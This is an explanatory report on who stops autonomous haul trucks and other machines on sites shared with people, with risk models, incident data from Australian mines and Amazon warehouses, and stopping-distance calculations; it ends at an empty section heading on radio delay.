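# Human and automatic stopping decisions where people work alongside autonomous machines

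## Who can stop an autonomous machine, and in what ways

Autonomous machines work without a person at the controls. Mines use them to haul and drill, farms to spray crops, and construction firms to compact soil. Few workplaces automate all at once, so for years the new machines share the ground with manned vehicles and people on foot. Such a workplace is a mixed site. When danger appears there, the command to stop can come from a person, from the machine's control system, or from both in a set sequence.

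*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a collision at an open-pit mine that involved most of the parties who can stop an autonomous machine. Autonomous trucks were hauling waste rock on the night shift. A control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under the bucket of an excavator on the pit floor. A water cart, a manned truck that sprays haul roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked them on the ground or announced their use. The water cart's driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go, and tried to get clear after recognising the path. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h.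 It detected the water cart but could not respond in time. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

### Who might order a stop, and what they can see

The control room operator in that collision was a supervisor, someone who oversees one or more autonomous machines from a cab or a control room and steps in when needed. A supervisor has the plan on screen, with the machines' positions and assigned routes, but often can't see the ground directly. Rio Tinto monitors its trucks in the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia, from a centre in Perth about 1,500 km away, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*. A distant supervisor also can't hear or smell the machines or feel them vibrate. The NSW Resources Regulator warns in *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), its guideline for mines in New South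 Wales, that this makes it harder to notice a developing fault quickly.

The driver of a manned vehicle can see the road and may also have a site awareness display, which shows where autonomous machines are and where they intend to go. The display helps only if the driver looks at it and takes in what it shows, as the water cart driver found. Unlike a supervisor, a driver can also brake or steer their own vehicle out of the way.

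Field workers work near the machines, on foot or in manned vehicles. Someone on foot may have the closest view of a truck but be unable to see its route. Lights on the truck can show whether it is in autonomous mode, but not where it will turn.

Some mines give these workers a stop button. Caterpillar's product page for *Cat Command for Hauling*, one of the main haulage systems, specifies a stop device for each person who enters the autonomous operating zone, the area where machines may run autonomously. According to Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012), pressing the button on the handheld device sends a radio signal to every autonomous truck within about 300 m. Each truck that receives the signal begins a controlled stop, so the worker does not need to know which truck is dangerous. The signal bypasses the normal autonomy system, so it works even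 when the control room has lost contact with a truck. Afterwards, everyone who pressed a button must clear the stop, and the trucks then wait for the control room to give them a new task.

### Four ways to share the decision

Suppose the truck and the water cart are still some distance apart, but their paths will cross. One arrangement leaves the decision wholly to a person. The supervisor notices the conflict and orders the truck to stop, and if the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the truck drives on. In another, the control system alerts the supervisor and proposes a stop, but the truck keeps moving until the supervisor agrees. Under a veto arrangement, the truck begins to stop and the supervisor can cancel the stop. Finally, the truck can stop on its own when its sensors detect the water cart and report the event afterwards.

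A human-in-the-loop stop happens only if a person orders or approves it. An automatic stop is one that the machine starts itself, without waiting for a person, even if a supervisor can cancel it. When a truck requests approval to stop and nobody answers, it keeps moving. When it gives notice of an automatic stop and nobody cancels, it stops.

Equipment on the market also differs in whether it only warns or also acts. The NSW Resources Regulator uses the term "proximity detection technology" for devices that scan for vehicles and people and warn of them. A mine that fits only these devices relies on a person to stop the machine. "Collision avoidance technology" scans in the same way but also acts, as when a reversing radar applies the brakes.

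Most sites have more than one way to stop a machine. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's code of practice, treats a moving machine's failure to stop on command as a reportable incident, whether the command comes from the control room or from the machine's own on-board system. Which method should come first depends largely on how much time a person has and on the consequences of an unnecessary stop.

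### Levels of automation

Manufacturers usually describe a machine by its level of automation. *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025) is the off-road equivalent of the familiar scales for road cars and has six levels. It comes from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a North American trade group whose members make farm, construction, mining and forestry equipment.

| Level | Who watches for danger | Construction example |
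|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | The operator alone | Basic excavator |
| 1, assisted operation | The operator alone, who also manages most functions | Two- or three-dimensional machine guidance |
| 2, partial automation | The operator alone, while the machine manages most functions | Grade control with automatic steering |
| 3, conditional automation | The operator, on board or remote, supervises actively; the machine detects obstacles and alerts the operator | Remote excavator operation |
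| 4, supervised autonomy | The operator supervises passively; the machine can stop itself at an obstacle and alert the operator | Autonomous soil compaction |
| 5, unsupervised autonomy | The machine; the task needs no supervision | Autonomous haul truck |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is the important one for stopping. At level 3, the machine helps the operator notice an obstacle, but the operator remains responsible for safeguarding the machine. At level 4, the machine can stop itself and pass the problem to the operator, which is the stop-then-report arrangement. The scale has no separate level for consent or veto. AEM also notes that an operator can take control at any time at every level, including the highest.

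The haul truck is an awkward example of level 5, because a person in the control room had just chosen the truck's route before the water cart collision, and mining companies do monitor their fleets. The definition in ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, allows for this human involvement better. As reproduced by the NSW Resources Regulator, it describes a machine in autonomous mode as performing all its safety-critical functions without operator interaction, though an operator may still supply a destination. A buyer can learn from the level roughly how much a machine can do unaided, but the level is a poor guide to who on a particular site has the authority, or the button, to stop it.

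### Slowing down, stopping and cutting power

An autonomous machine can slow down before it stops. *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles* (Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä, 2023), a report from the Finnish research institute VTT, describes a machine with two sets of sensors. The long-range set detects an object at, for example, 10 m and slows the machine. The short-range set stops it and has to be more dependable. The two tasks are split because, when the report was written, the researchers found it difficult to obtain long-range outdoor sensors dependable enough to stop the machine.

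Slowing down protects people only if the lower speed gives them a real chance to avoid the machine and the control system monitors that speed. No single speed limit suits every machine. Malm and colleagues cite a limit of 250 mm per second for industrial robots and a draft standard under which people may be able to avoid a hazard moving at less than 1 m per second. The haul truck in the collision was travelling at about 11 m per second.

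A safeguard triggers an automatic stop, called a protective stop, if a machine exceeds its reduced speed, and can also do so when a person is detected in the machine's path. A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action on a dedicated device, such as pressing a button. This stop overrides every other function. Machines must have an emergency stop, but the standards class it as a complementary measure that may not replace other safeguards. After an emergency stop, someone has to acknowledge it and then start the machine, both by hand.

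Neither name settles what happens to the power. Engineers describe that with three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power immediately from the actuators, the parts that drive the machine's movements. The circuits can be simple, and the machine needs a manual restart.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

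An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop leaves the actuators live, which allows a quick restart, but Malm and colleagues consider it unsafe without additional measures because the machine can move again. The usual remedy is to add sensors that trigger a category 0 stop if they detect movement during the category 2 stop.

Cutting the power at once can make a moving heavy vehicle more dangerous. A truck with a dead engine will still roll downhill unless its brakes hold it, and a truck that loses power to its steering may leave its path. The international steering standard therefore requires wheeled earth-moving machines that can exceed 20 km/h to have a secondary steering system that takes over automatically when the primary one loses power. Caterpillar's handheld device starts a controlled stop rather than a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately.

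Each of these stops is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, in which it cannot cause harm. This usually means standing still, but some machines have to keep running to stay stable or to supply ventilation or cooling.

### How far the transition has gone

Open-pit haul trucks are the best-counted autonomous machines. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) put the number of autonomous haul trucks on surface mines at 5,684 as of July 2026. That total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so the number running without a driver is lower. The count was 3,832 a year earlier and 2,080 the year before that, according to Singh (2026) in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*. Singh also repeats a forecast of close to 5,000 trucks by 2030, which the July 2026 count had already passed.

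Nearly all of the recent growth in autonomous mining trucks has been in China. Mining Technology gives GlobalData's figures for China as 562 trucks in July 2024 and 2,090 in July 2025, and the count reached 3,843 by July 2026. One Chinese supplier, CiDi, had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous trucks by August 2026, according to Gonzalez's *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (2026). Fleets elsewhere are older and grew more slowly, from 1,742 trucks in July 2025 to 1,841 in July 2026, or about 6%. Komatsu, which brought the first commercial system to market in 2008, commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class in April 2026 (Komatsu, 2026). Some owners convert trucks they already have. The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia runs 78 converted trucks, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*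 (2026).

A few mine sites have almost fully converted to autonomous machines, but the great majority of the world's mining equipment still has an operator on board. Nordqvist reports that about 90% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in the Pilbara are autonomous, while China has many driverless mining trucks but they make up only roughly 10% of its total. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) gives a worldwide share of 4.2%, up from less than 1% in 2020. That figure also covers underground trucks, loaders and surface drills, and it counts remotely operated machines along with autonomous ones. Ten mines have 30% of these remotely operated and autonomous machines.

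### Why people remain on a mostly autonomous site

A figure such as 90% describes only haul trucks and leaves out the other people who work on the haul roads. The NSW Resources Regulator lists the work that brings people into the autonomous operating zone: inspecting the workplace and the machines, maintenance and repair, looking after the roads, driving service vehicles, and changing shifts on equipment that people still operate. The trucks cannot run for long without most of this work. Automation also moves some of the danger from drivers, who leave the cab, to maintenance workers, who still have to walk up to the machine to find a fault.

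Road watering may eventually come off the list. Komatsu is extending its automation to water trucks, and Construction Equipment Guide reported that Caterpillar's first autonomous water truck was operating at Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine. In the collision described above, an autonomous water truck would have had no driver to injure, but the intersection would still have been unmarked.

Surveying is harder to eliminate. The trucks follow a digital map of the pit, but the pit changes as the excavators dig, so someone has to check the map against the ground. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists failure to update survey plans as a human error that can send a machine into an area where it should not be. Its list of risks also includes failure to convert a virtual intersection into a real one, the fault that led to the water cart collision.

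People get closest to an autonomous machine when they recover one that has stopped. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two trucks that halted, as designed, when a communications trailer failed and the wireless network lost coverage. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually. The automatic stop had not put the trucks in a safe state, and both drove forward as the operators were trying to board.

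## Estimating accident risk while people and autonomous machines share a site

As a mine automates, the remaining drivers meet fewer manned trucks and more autonomous ones. Accident risk may fall steadily or rise before it falls, depending mainly on how dangerous it is for a driver to meet an autonomous truck compared with a manned one.

### A model based on encounters

Suppose a site has a fixed number of vehicles, any two of them are equally likely to meet, and a share p of them is autonomous. For two vehicles picked at random, the chance that both have drivers is (1−p)². The chance that both are autonomous is p², and the chance of one of each is 2p(1−p). Each type of encounter carries its own risk, meaning the expected harm to people: r_mm for two manned vehicles, r_ma for a manned and an autonomous one, and r_aa for two autonomous ones. Weighting each risk by its chance, and halving throughout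 so as not to count each pair twice, makes the site's risk proportional to

r_mm(1−p)²/2 + r_ma·p(1−p) + r_aa·p²/2

The first autonomous truck can meet only manned trucks, so it replaces some manned encounters with mixed ones. The risk therefore rises at first only if r_ma is greater than r_mm. If r_ma is also greater than r_aa, the risk peaks at p = (r_ma − r_mm)/(2r_ma − r_mm − r_aa).

If r_mm = 1, r_ma = 2 and r_aa = 0, the expression becomes 1/2 + p − 3p²/2. Risk peaks at p = 1/3, where it is a third higher than at the all-manned site, and returns to its starting level only when two-thirds of the vehicles are autonomous. The table shows how strongly the results depend on r_ma, with risk at the all-manned site set to 100 and the other two values unchanged.

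| Autonomous share of vehicles | r_ma = 0.5 | r_ma = 1 | r_ma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 96 | 128 |
| 33% | 67 | 89 | 133 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 67% | 33 | 56 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative. Zero is a reasonable value for r_aa because two driverless trucks can wreck each other without hurting anyone. Two collided without casualties at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in March 2019, a month after a similar collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek, as Leonida reported in the trade magazine E&MJ.

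A rough starting value for r_ma is half of r_mm, as in the first column, because a mixed encounter endangers one driver instead of two. This assumes that mixed and manned encounters are equally likely to end in a collision and that the vehicles are of similar size. Halving does not work when a haul truck meets a light vehicle, because the truck driver was never in much danger. On 24 July 2026, a haul truck and a light vehicle collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The light vehicle's passenger died and its driver went to hospital, while the truck driver was unhurt, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). Removing the truck's driver would not by itself have reduced the harm.

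The share p must be calculated from all vehicles on the roads, including the manned service vehicles that remain after a mine has automated its haul trucks. A site with 40 autonomous haul trucks and 60 manned vehicles has p = 0.4. This puts it almost at the peak in the right-hand column, although its managers may consider the conversion finished.

### Risk to each remaining driver

Site risk can fall simply because fewer drivers are on site to be hurt. Dividing site risk by the share of vehicles that still have drivers gives the average risk to each driver. When r_aa is 0, this average is r_mm(1−p)/2 + r_ma·p, which rises with p if r_ma is more than half of r_mm.

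With r_ma = 2, the average driver's risk nearly quadruples, from 0.5 to almost 2, by the time only a few manned vehicles are left. With r_ma = 1, the site total never rises, but the risk to each remaining driver still doubles. A manager who tracks only the total would see an improvement and miss the increased risk to the water cart drivers.

### A simulation that cannot show a rise

In *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions*, Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues (2025) modelled haulage at an open-pit mine with a manned fleet, a 20% autonomous fleet and a fully autonomous one. They used accident records from 2009 to 2021 and concentrated on newly hired drivers as the worst case. On the morning shift, the average yearly probability of a collision was 0.209 for the manned fleet, 0.188 for the 20% autonomous fleet and 0.017 for the fully autonomous one.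 These results can't show whether risk rises early on, because the simulation's assumptions rule out such a rise.

Goli and colleagues calculate the hybrid fleet's accident rate as a weighted average. They attribute 85% of truck accidents to human error and assume that an autonomous truck avoids all of these. They assign the full accident rate to the 80% of the fleet driven by people and 15% of that rate to the autonomous 20%, which gives a hybrid rate of 83% of the original. Because it is an average, the hybrid rate cannot exceed the rate for a fleet driven entirely by people. The encounter model gives the same straight-line fall when r_ma is exactly halfway between r_mm and r_aa. Goli and colleagues mention a correction for interactions between people and autonomous trucks, but their equations for the hybrid fleet contain no such term.

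The 85% is also a doubtful measure of what automation prevents. Komatsu cites a similar figure for coal mines, also from the US Bureau of Mines, and describes it as the share of accidents at least partly attributable to human error. Some of those errors are made by people who remain on site after automation replaces the truck drivers.

### What the encounter model leaves out

The model does not include people on foot. Their risk needs a separate term, which would depend on whether an autonomous truck detects and avoids a person better than a driver does.

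The model also ignores accidents that involve only one vehicle, and these kill many truck drivers. *Haul truck safety research* (Bickson, 2022) breaks down 54 US haul truck accidents from 2005 to 2021, based on an analysis of fatalities. Of these, 21 involved berms, the earth banks along the edges of haul roads, and 12 happened at dump points. Only 13 involved pedestrians or other vehicles. Running trucks without drivers removes the person most at risk at a berm or dump point.

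Adding those two kinds of accident to the example in the same proportion, 33 to 13, makes total risk fall from the first autonomous truck onwards, even with r_ma = 2. At p = 1/3, total risk is about 14% lower than at the start, although the risk from encounters is a third higher. Automation can therefore save lives overall while making the roads more dangerous for the people still driving on them.

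Handovers blur the model's categories because a truck can change from autonomous to manned mid-shift. An engineer at the equipment supplier Wabtec, quoted in North American Mining's *Issues in collision avoidance* (2025), describes a case in which the new driver fails to switch on the collision avoidance system, so for a while the truck has neither form of protection. Recovering a stopped truck creates similar gaps in protection.

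Separating traffic can matter more than any of these. According to a mining consultant quoted by Leonida, mines commonly start their autonomous fleet in a separate area, often where they are stripping waste rock, and keep manned trucks on the ore. They mix the fleets once the autonomous system has proved itself. Suncor, which mines oil sands in Canada, began its commercial-scale trial with six autonomous trucks and one shovel in a separate part of the operation and ran it that way for about two years.

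In the model, separation multiplies the middle term by the fraction of mixed encounters that remain. When r_ma = 2, halving these encounters is enough to prevent an early rise in risk. Risk may then rise on the day the mine opens the boundary between the two fleets. In the example, with a third of the vehicles autonomous and complete separation, the risk is 0.22. Letting the fleets mix triples it to 0.67, even though the number of trucks stays the same.

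### Measuring the ratio on a real site

To apply the model, a site has to estimate r_ma relative to r_mm, which requires counting both encounters and incidents. The site can count encounters from the position logs of vehicles with site awareness displays if it first defines an encounter, for example as two moving vehicles passing within 50 m of each other.

Suppose that in one month a site logs 10,000 manned encounters with 5 near misses and 4,000 mixed encounters with 4. The rates are 0.5 and 1 per thousand, so mixed encounters look twice as risky. But with so few near misses, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.4 to 9. The site could not tell from one month whether mixing its traffic had made the roads safer or more dangerous. It would need to count for longer, preferably starting before the first autonomous truck arrives, and keep its traffic separate in the meantime.

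The two rates also have to cover the same kinds of events. An autonomous truck can record every close approach, whereas a manned fleet relies on drivers to report them. Without a correction, the autonomous trucks will look worse than they are.

### Incident rates before and after automation

The most detailed before-and-after record comes from the Jimblebar mine. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) classified 998 haul truck incidents from the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine moved from manned to driverless haulage. They do not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) identify it in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*. The incident rate for manned and driverless trucks together fell 91%, from 589 to 51 per million hours driven.

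The rate rose by 46% in the second year, to 858, and then fell to 724, 540 and 51. The encounter model produces this pattern when mixed encounters are the more dangerous kind, but the figures are weak evidence for the model. The count includes everything from strained backs to trucks drifting out of their lanes, and the mine had been operating only since 2013, so much else was changing.

The figures are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole site and period, which is higher than the rate in any single year. An average cannot exceed every yearly rate if both are calculated from the same incidents and hours. The averages for manned and driverless trucks, 968 and 866, differ by only 11%. The 91% fall may well reflect a real improvement, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

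The types of incident are more informative than the totals. Drivers of manned trucks had 136 injuries, mostly to backs, shoulders and necks from rough roads and heavy loading. The driverless operation had three injuries, all to people working on the trucks. Most of the reduction came from no longer having drivers in the trucks.

For the people still operating other machines, the results were mixed:

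| Source of danger | Manned truck incidents | Driverless truck incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cleaning up around the excavator | 3 | 66 |
| Machines working on the road | 5 | 22 |
| Light vehicles | 15 | 5 |

The manned trucks drove somewhat more hours than the driverless ones, so driving hours do not explain the increases. In the loading area, the control system could move a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and the truck would then surprise a dozer operator who was not watching the display. Breaches of the right-of-way rules between haul trucks fell from 74 to none because the control system decides which truck may use a section of road.

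Reporting distorts the comparison in both directions. After lane breaches, the largest group of driverless incidents was 135 detections of a possible collision with another machine, many of which a driver might never have reported. But the mine had filed a large share of its driverless incidents under financial impact instead of safety, and Pascoe and colleagues found them only after widening their search. A site that compares incident rates should check its own database for the same problem.

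BHP has reported 75% fewer collision incidents with Jimblebar's autonomous trucks than at its mines without autonomous haulage. That comparison is closer to what is needed for the model, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick give no hours or incident counts for it. Jimblebar is also a newer mine than some of the others, and its roads and traffic may differ.

Rio Tinto's comparison has a clear denominator, truck hours. Its autonomous sites had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours and its manned sites about 2.76, a tenfold difference. This makes it unlikely that r_ma is greater than r_mm at those sites, at least for near misses. If autonomous trucks never have near misses with each other, and half the vehicles they meet are manned, the tenfold difference implies that a mixed encounter is about a fifth as likely to produce a near miss as a manned one. Mixed encounters could be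 riskier than manned ones only if manned vehicles made up less than about a tenth of the vehicles the autonomous trucks met. That share seems too low, because light vehicles, dozers and water carts still use the roads.

The inference assumes that the two groups of sites are otherwise alike and count near misses in the same way. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the sites may differ because most of the autonomous ones are in Australia. The figures also come from established operations, so they cannot rule out a rise in the first months of mixed traffic.

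### How manned vehicles and autonomous trucks collide

The regulator's files give a better idea of how things go wrong than company rates, which measure how often they do. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) examined 53 short summaries of incidents involving autonomous haul trucks that mines had reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered the stretch of road that the control system had assigned to a truck, which made the truck brake. The vehicles collided in seven of these cases, including the water cart collision. Another ten incidents involved loss of traction, mostly on wet roads.

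The 39% collision rate among reported encroachments (seven of 18) cannot be applied to all encroachments, because mines report the serious cases and seldom report an uneventful stop to the regulator. Jimblebar alone logged 135 proximity detections in five years, while the state's summaries include 18 encroachments over more than eleven years. The summaries also omit truck hours and a matching set of manned truck incidents, so they cannot be used to determine whether mixed encounters are more dangerous than manned ones. However, they show that an automatic stop often fails to prevent a collision when a driver enters the truck's path late.

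Drivers may also change their behaviour once they have seen the trucks stop. In a near miss in 2018, an autonomous truck braked for a light vehicle at an intersection, and the light vehicle kept going, passing less than 10 m in front of it. The driver neither gave way nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think it likely that the driver was relying on the truck to stop. If so, r_ma could increase as drivers grow used to the trucks, even if the trucks perform as well as before.

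Slower machines have collided with manned vehicles too. An autonomous drill rig in Western Australia hit a parked light vehicle in 2018. The following year, a semi-autonomous dozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into a manned excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. Nobody was hurt in either case.

### Other incidents and recent deaths

In other cases, people were close to the machine but escaped injury. *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* (Australia's Mining Monthly) describes an excavator operator who lowered the bucket and left the cab after communications failed. Communications came back as the operator was returning, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator before the operator could move the boom. *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* (QMEB) reports that on 13 May 2024, five workers repairing a broken-down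 train in Western Australia received a mayday call and got away before an automated Rio Tinto ore train hit it.

At BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile, an autonomous truck hit a shovel on 25 August, weeks after the company announced that one unit of the mine was fully autonomous. Another truck had overturned. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that the union said the rollover happened a week before the collision, while BHP said one of the incidents happened in March. The union mentioned no injuries but pointed out that people still work in the area, for example maintaining roads. BHP said nobody was exposed in the shovel collision.

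Neither these reports nor the 53 summaries, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe them, attribute a death to an autonomous haul truck. The truck in the fatal Peak Downs collision in July 2026 had a driver, so that collision belongs under r_mm. On 6 July 2026, a collision between two haul trucks killed the driver of one of them, according to the *Fatality Alert* (2026) from MSHA, the US mine safety regulator. The alert does not say whether the other truck was manned or autonomous, so the death should not be counted for or against automation without further information.

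Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem than any single unclear case. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident records internationally but could obtain detailed descriptions only from Australia. They also searched 91,957 US incident records from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment. Neither search covers the large Chinese fleets. The supplier CiDi alone has vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to Nordqvist. The absence of a known death in Australia is weak evidence about the risk at those sites.

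### Severe and minor injuries in warehouses

Warehouses have far more workers than mines and therefore more injuries to analyse. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, as reported in George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

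Given these two percentages, total injuries would rise unless severe injuries had made up about two-thirds or more of the original total. A site could therefore report more injuries after automating even though fewer people were seriously hurt.

Other analyses disagree even about serious injuries. A report by SOC, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other warehouses, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. The investigative outlet Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon found lower rates of recordable and lost-time incidents at its robotic sites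 in its own data for 2022.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious injury. Amazon objected to Reveal's classification and said that the recovery time Amazon gives workers had inflated the numbers. A definition based on time away from work can put a strained shoulder in the same category as a crushed hand. The figures also cover different years, and simple comparisons between warehouses cannot separate the effect of robots from differences in size, products or staff. Burtch and colleagues' result is more useful here because it separates severe from non-severe injuries, although it too compares different sites.

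The minor injuries probably came mostly from the faster, more repetitive handling left to workers once robots took over the walking, rather than from collisions. Carrier Management (2020), also drawing on Reveal's work, reports that Amazon expected workers to scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. Automation at Jimblebar removed the driver from the job that caused the strains, whereas the warehouses kept people in the job that strained them and sped it up. An encounter model would not capture this harm, so a site should record strains and collisions separately.

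### What a record of zero injuries can show

Suppliers often make a simpler case for automation. Komatsu's promotional article *AHS and Safety* states that there have been "zero injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008". That is false for the industry as a whole, though it could be true of Komatsu's own trucks. The water cart driver suffered minor injuries in 2014, according to WorkSafe WA, and Pascoe and colleagues recorded that a technician was hurt when a truck's retarder, a braking device, engaged suddenly during a test.

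Caterpillar is more careful, claiming no lost-time injury in 90 million miles of autonomous driving, according to the industry blog Open Autonomy. A lost-time injury keeps someone off work, so the claim could be true even if there had been minor injuries. Neither claim covers near misses such as the one in which two trucks moved while operators were boarding, which WorkSafe WA considered potentially serious.

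Even an accurate count of zero injuries is compatible with a substantial risk. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n. That value is the upper 95% bound, because at any higher rate a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. A site with no injuries in a year could therefore still have a true average of up to about three a year.

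Twenty trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 120,000 hours in their first year. If no one is injured in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is 25 per million hours, which is too loose to be very useful. Caterpillar's 90 million miles give an upper bound of one lost-time injury per 30 million miles. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, those 90 million miles took 6 million hours, so the bound is 0.5 injuries per million hours.

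Whether this clean record is better than that of manned trucks depends on how many injuries manned trucks would have caused over the same distance. If they would be expected to cause one, autonomous trucks with the same risk would still have a 37% chance of causing none. If they would be expected to cause ten, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and a clean record would be strong evidence of an improvement. A supplier that reports zero injuries should therefore also publish the operating hours and a comparable injury rate for manned trucks. Tonnage is a poor substitute. Komatsu's autonomous trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes, according to Pitts, but tonnage doesn't measure how long they drove or how often they encountered people.

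Total driving hours overstate exposure on a mixed site, because a truck cannot injure anyone when nobody is near it. If people were nearby for only 5% of those 6 million hours, the relevant exposure would be 300,000 hours. The upper bound would then be 10 lost-time injuries per million hours near people, twenty times the bound based on total driving hours.

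## Calculating whether a person has time to stop the machine

A short calculation can often show whether a collision happened because a person decided wrongly or because no decision could have come in time. It compares the delays in stopping the machine with the time budget, which is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

### From detection to standstill

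When an autonomous truck drives towards a stationary object, its sensors have to detect the object and its control system has to work out whether the object is in the way. If a supervisor makes the decision, an alert has to reach the control room, the supervisor has to respond, and the order has to travel back to the truck. The brakes then take a moment to build up force before the truck begins to slow.

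Until the brakes act, the truck keeps its speed v. If the delays add up to T seconds, it covers vT metres in that time. Braking at a constant rate a takes another v²/2a metres. A person or vehicle may also come closer by some distance d before the truck has stopped. The truck can therefore stop in time only if its detection range R satisfies

R ≥ vT + v²/2a + d

When the object is stationary, d is zero and the time budget is R/v − v/2a. All the delays have to fit inside it.

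Malm and colleagues list the components of a machine's response time, including some that are easy to forget. Uncertainty in a sensor's measurement counts as a delay, so an error of 1 m adds 0.1 s at 10 m/s. Load and terrain change the braking distance. The speed in the formula should be the machine's maximum speed unless its speed control is about as dependable as its stopping function, because a fault in the speed control could make the machine approach faster than the calculation allowed.

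Malm and colleagues assume that a person on foot walks towards the machine at 1.6 m/s. The technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people uses the same speed, rising to 2 m/s when the gap is under half a metre, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. Its calculation must use the worst-case delay for every component. The person keeps walking while the truck brakes, so d is 1.6 m/s multiplied by the whole stopping time, T + v/a.

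A manned vehicle is harder to account for. Malm and colleagues add the distance it travels during the delays, then assume that its driver brakes, because a collision is otherwise inevitable. The calculation therefore depends on that driver responding, even when the truck stops itself.

Leaving out a term can make a danger zone much too small. *The Detection System for a Danger State of a Collision* describes a camera system for construction sites. It uses the same stopping formula, with a reaction time of 1 s and a speed limit of 20 km/h, but sets the braking distance to zero, which gives a zone of 5.6 m. This may suit a machine that stops almost immediately, but a truck braking at 2 m/s² from 20 km/h would need another 7.7 m.

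### A worked example

Suppose a truck detects objects at 60 m, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a total machine delay of 0.5 s. Solving the formula for v gives 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) as the highest speed from which it can stop before hitting a stationary object. If a supervisor must approve the stop and takes 5 s to do so, the total delay rises to 5.5 s and the highest safe speed drops to 8 m/s (29 km/h).

| Time the supervisor takes | Highest safe speed, stationary object | Highest safe speed, person walking towards the truck |
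|---|---|---|
| None (automatic stop) | 52 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 1 s | 46 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 38 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 5 s | 29 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 10 s | 18 km/h | 13 km/h |

At 40 km/h, the time budget in this example is 2.6 s. The machine uses 0.5 s of it, which leaves 2.1 s for a person. A supervisor who needs 5 s can't prevent the collision at that speed, however good their judgement.

The braking rate should be checked as carefully as the human delay. Malm and colleagues illustrate stopping distances with a machine that stops from 10 m/s in one or two seconds, a braking rate of 5 to 10 m/s². A real truck slowed much less quickly in a July 2017 incident that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce from the Western Australian regulator's files. The truck lost traction coming down an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h, slowed to 9 km/h in about five seconds, and then slid for another four before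 stopping against an earth bank. Those times imply a braking rate of roughly 2.1 m/s² at first and 0.6 m/s² during the slide.

If the truck in the example could brake at only 1 m/s², its highest safe speed would be 38 km/h with an automatic stop and 24 km/h with a supervisor who takes 5 seconds to respond. A mine that sets its speed limit from a braking test on a dry road will therefore have too little margin when rain or the water cart has wet the road.

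### Radio delay and lost communication

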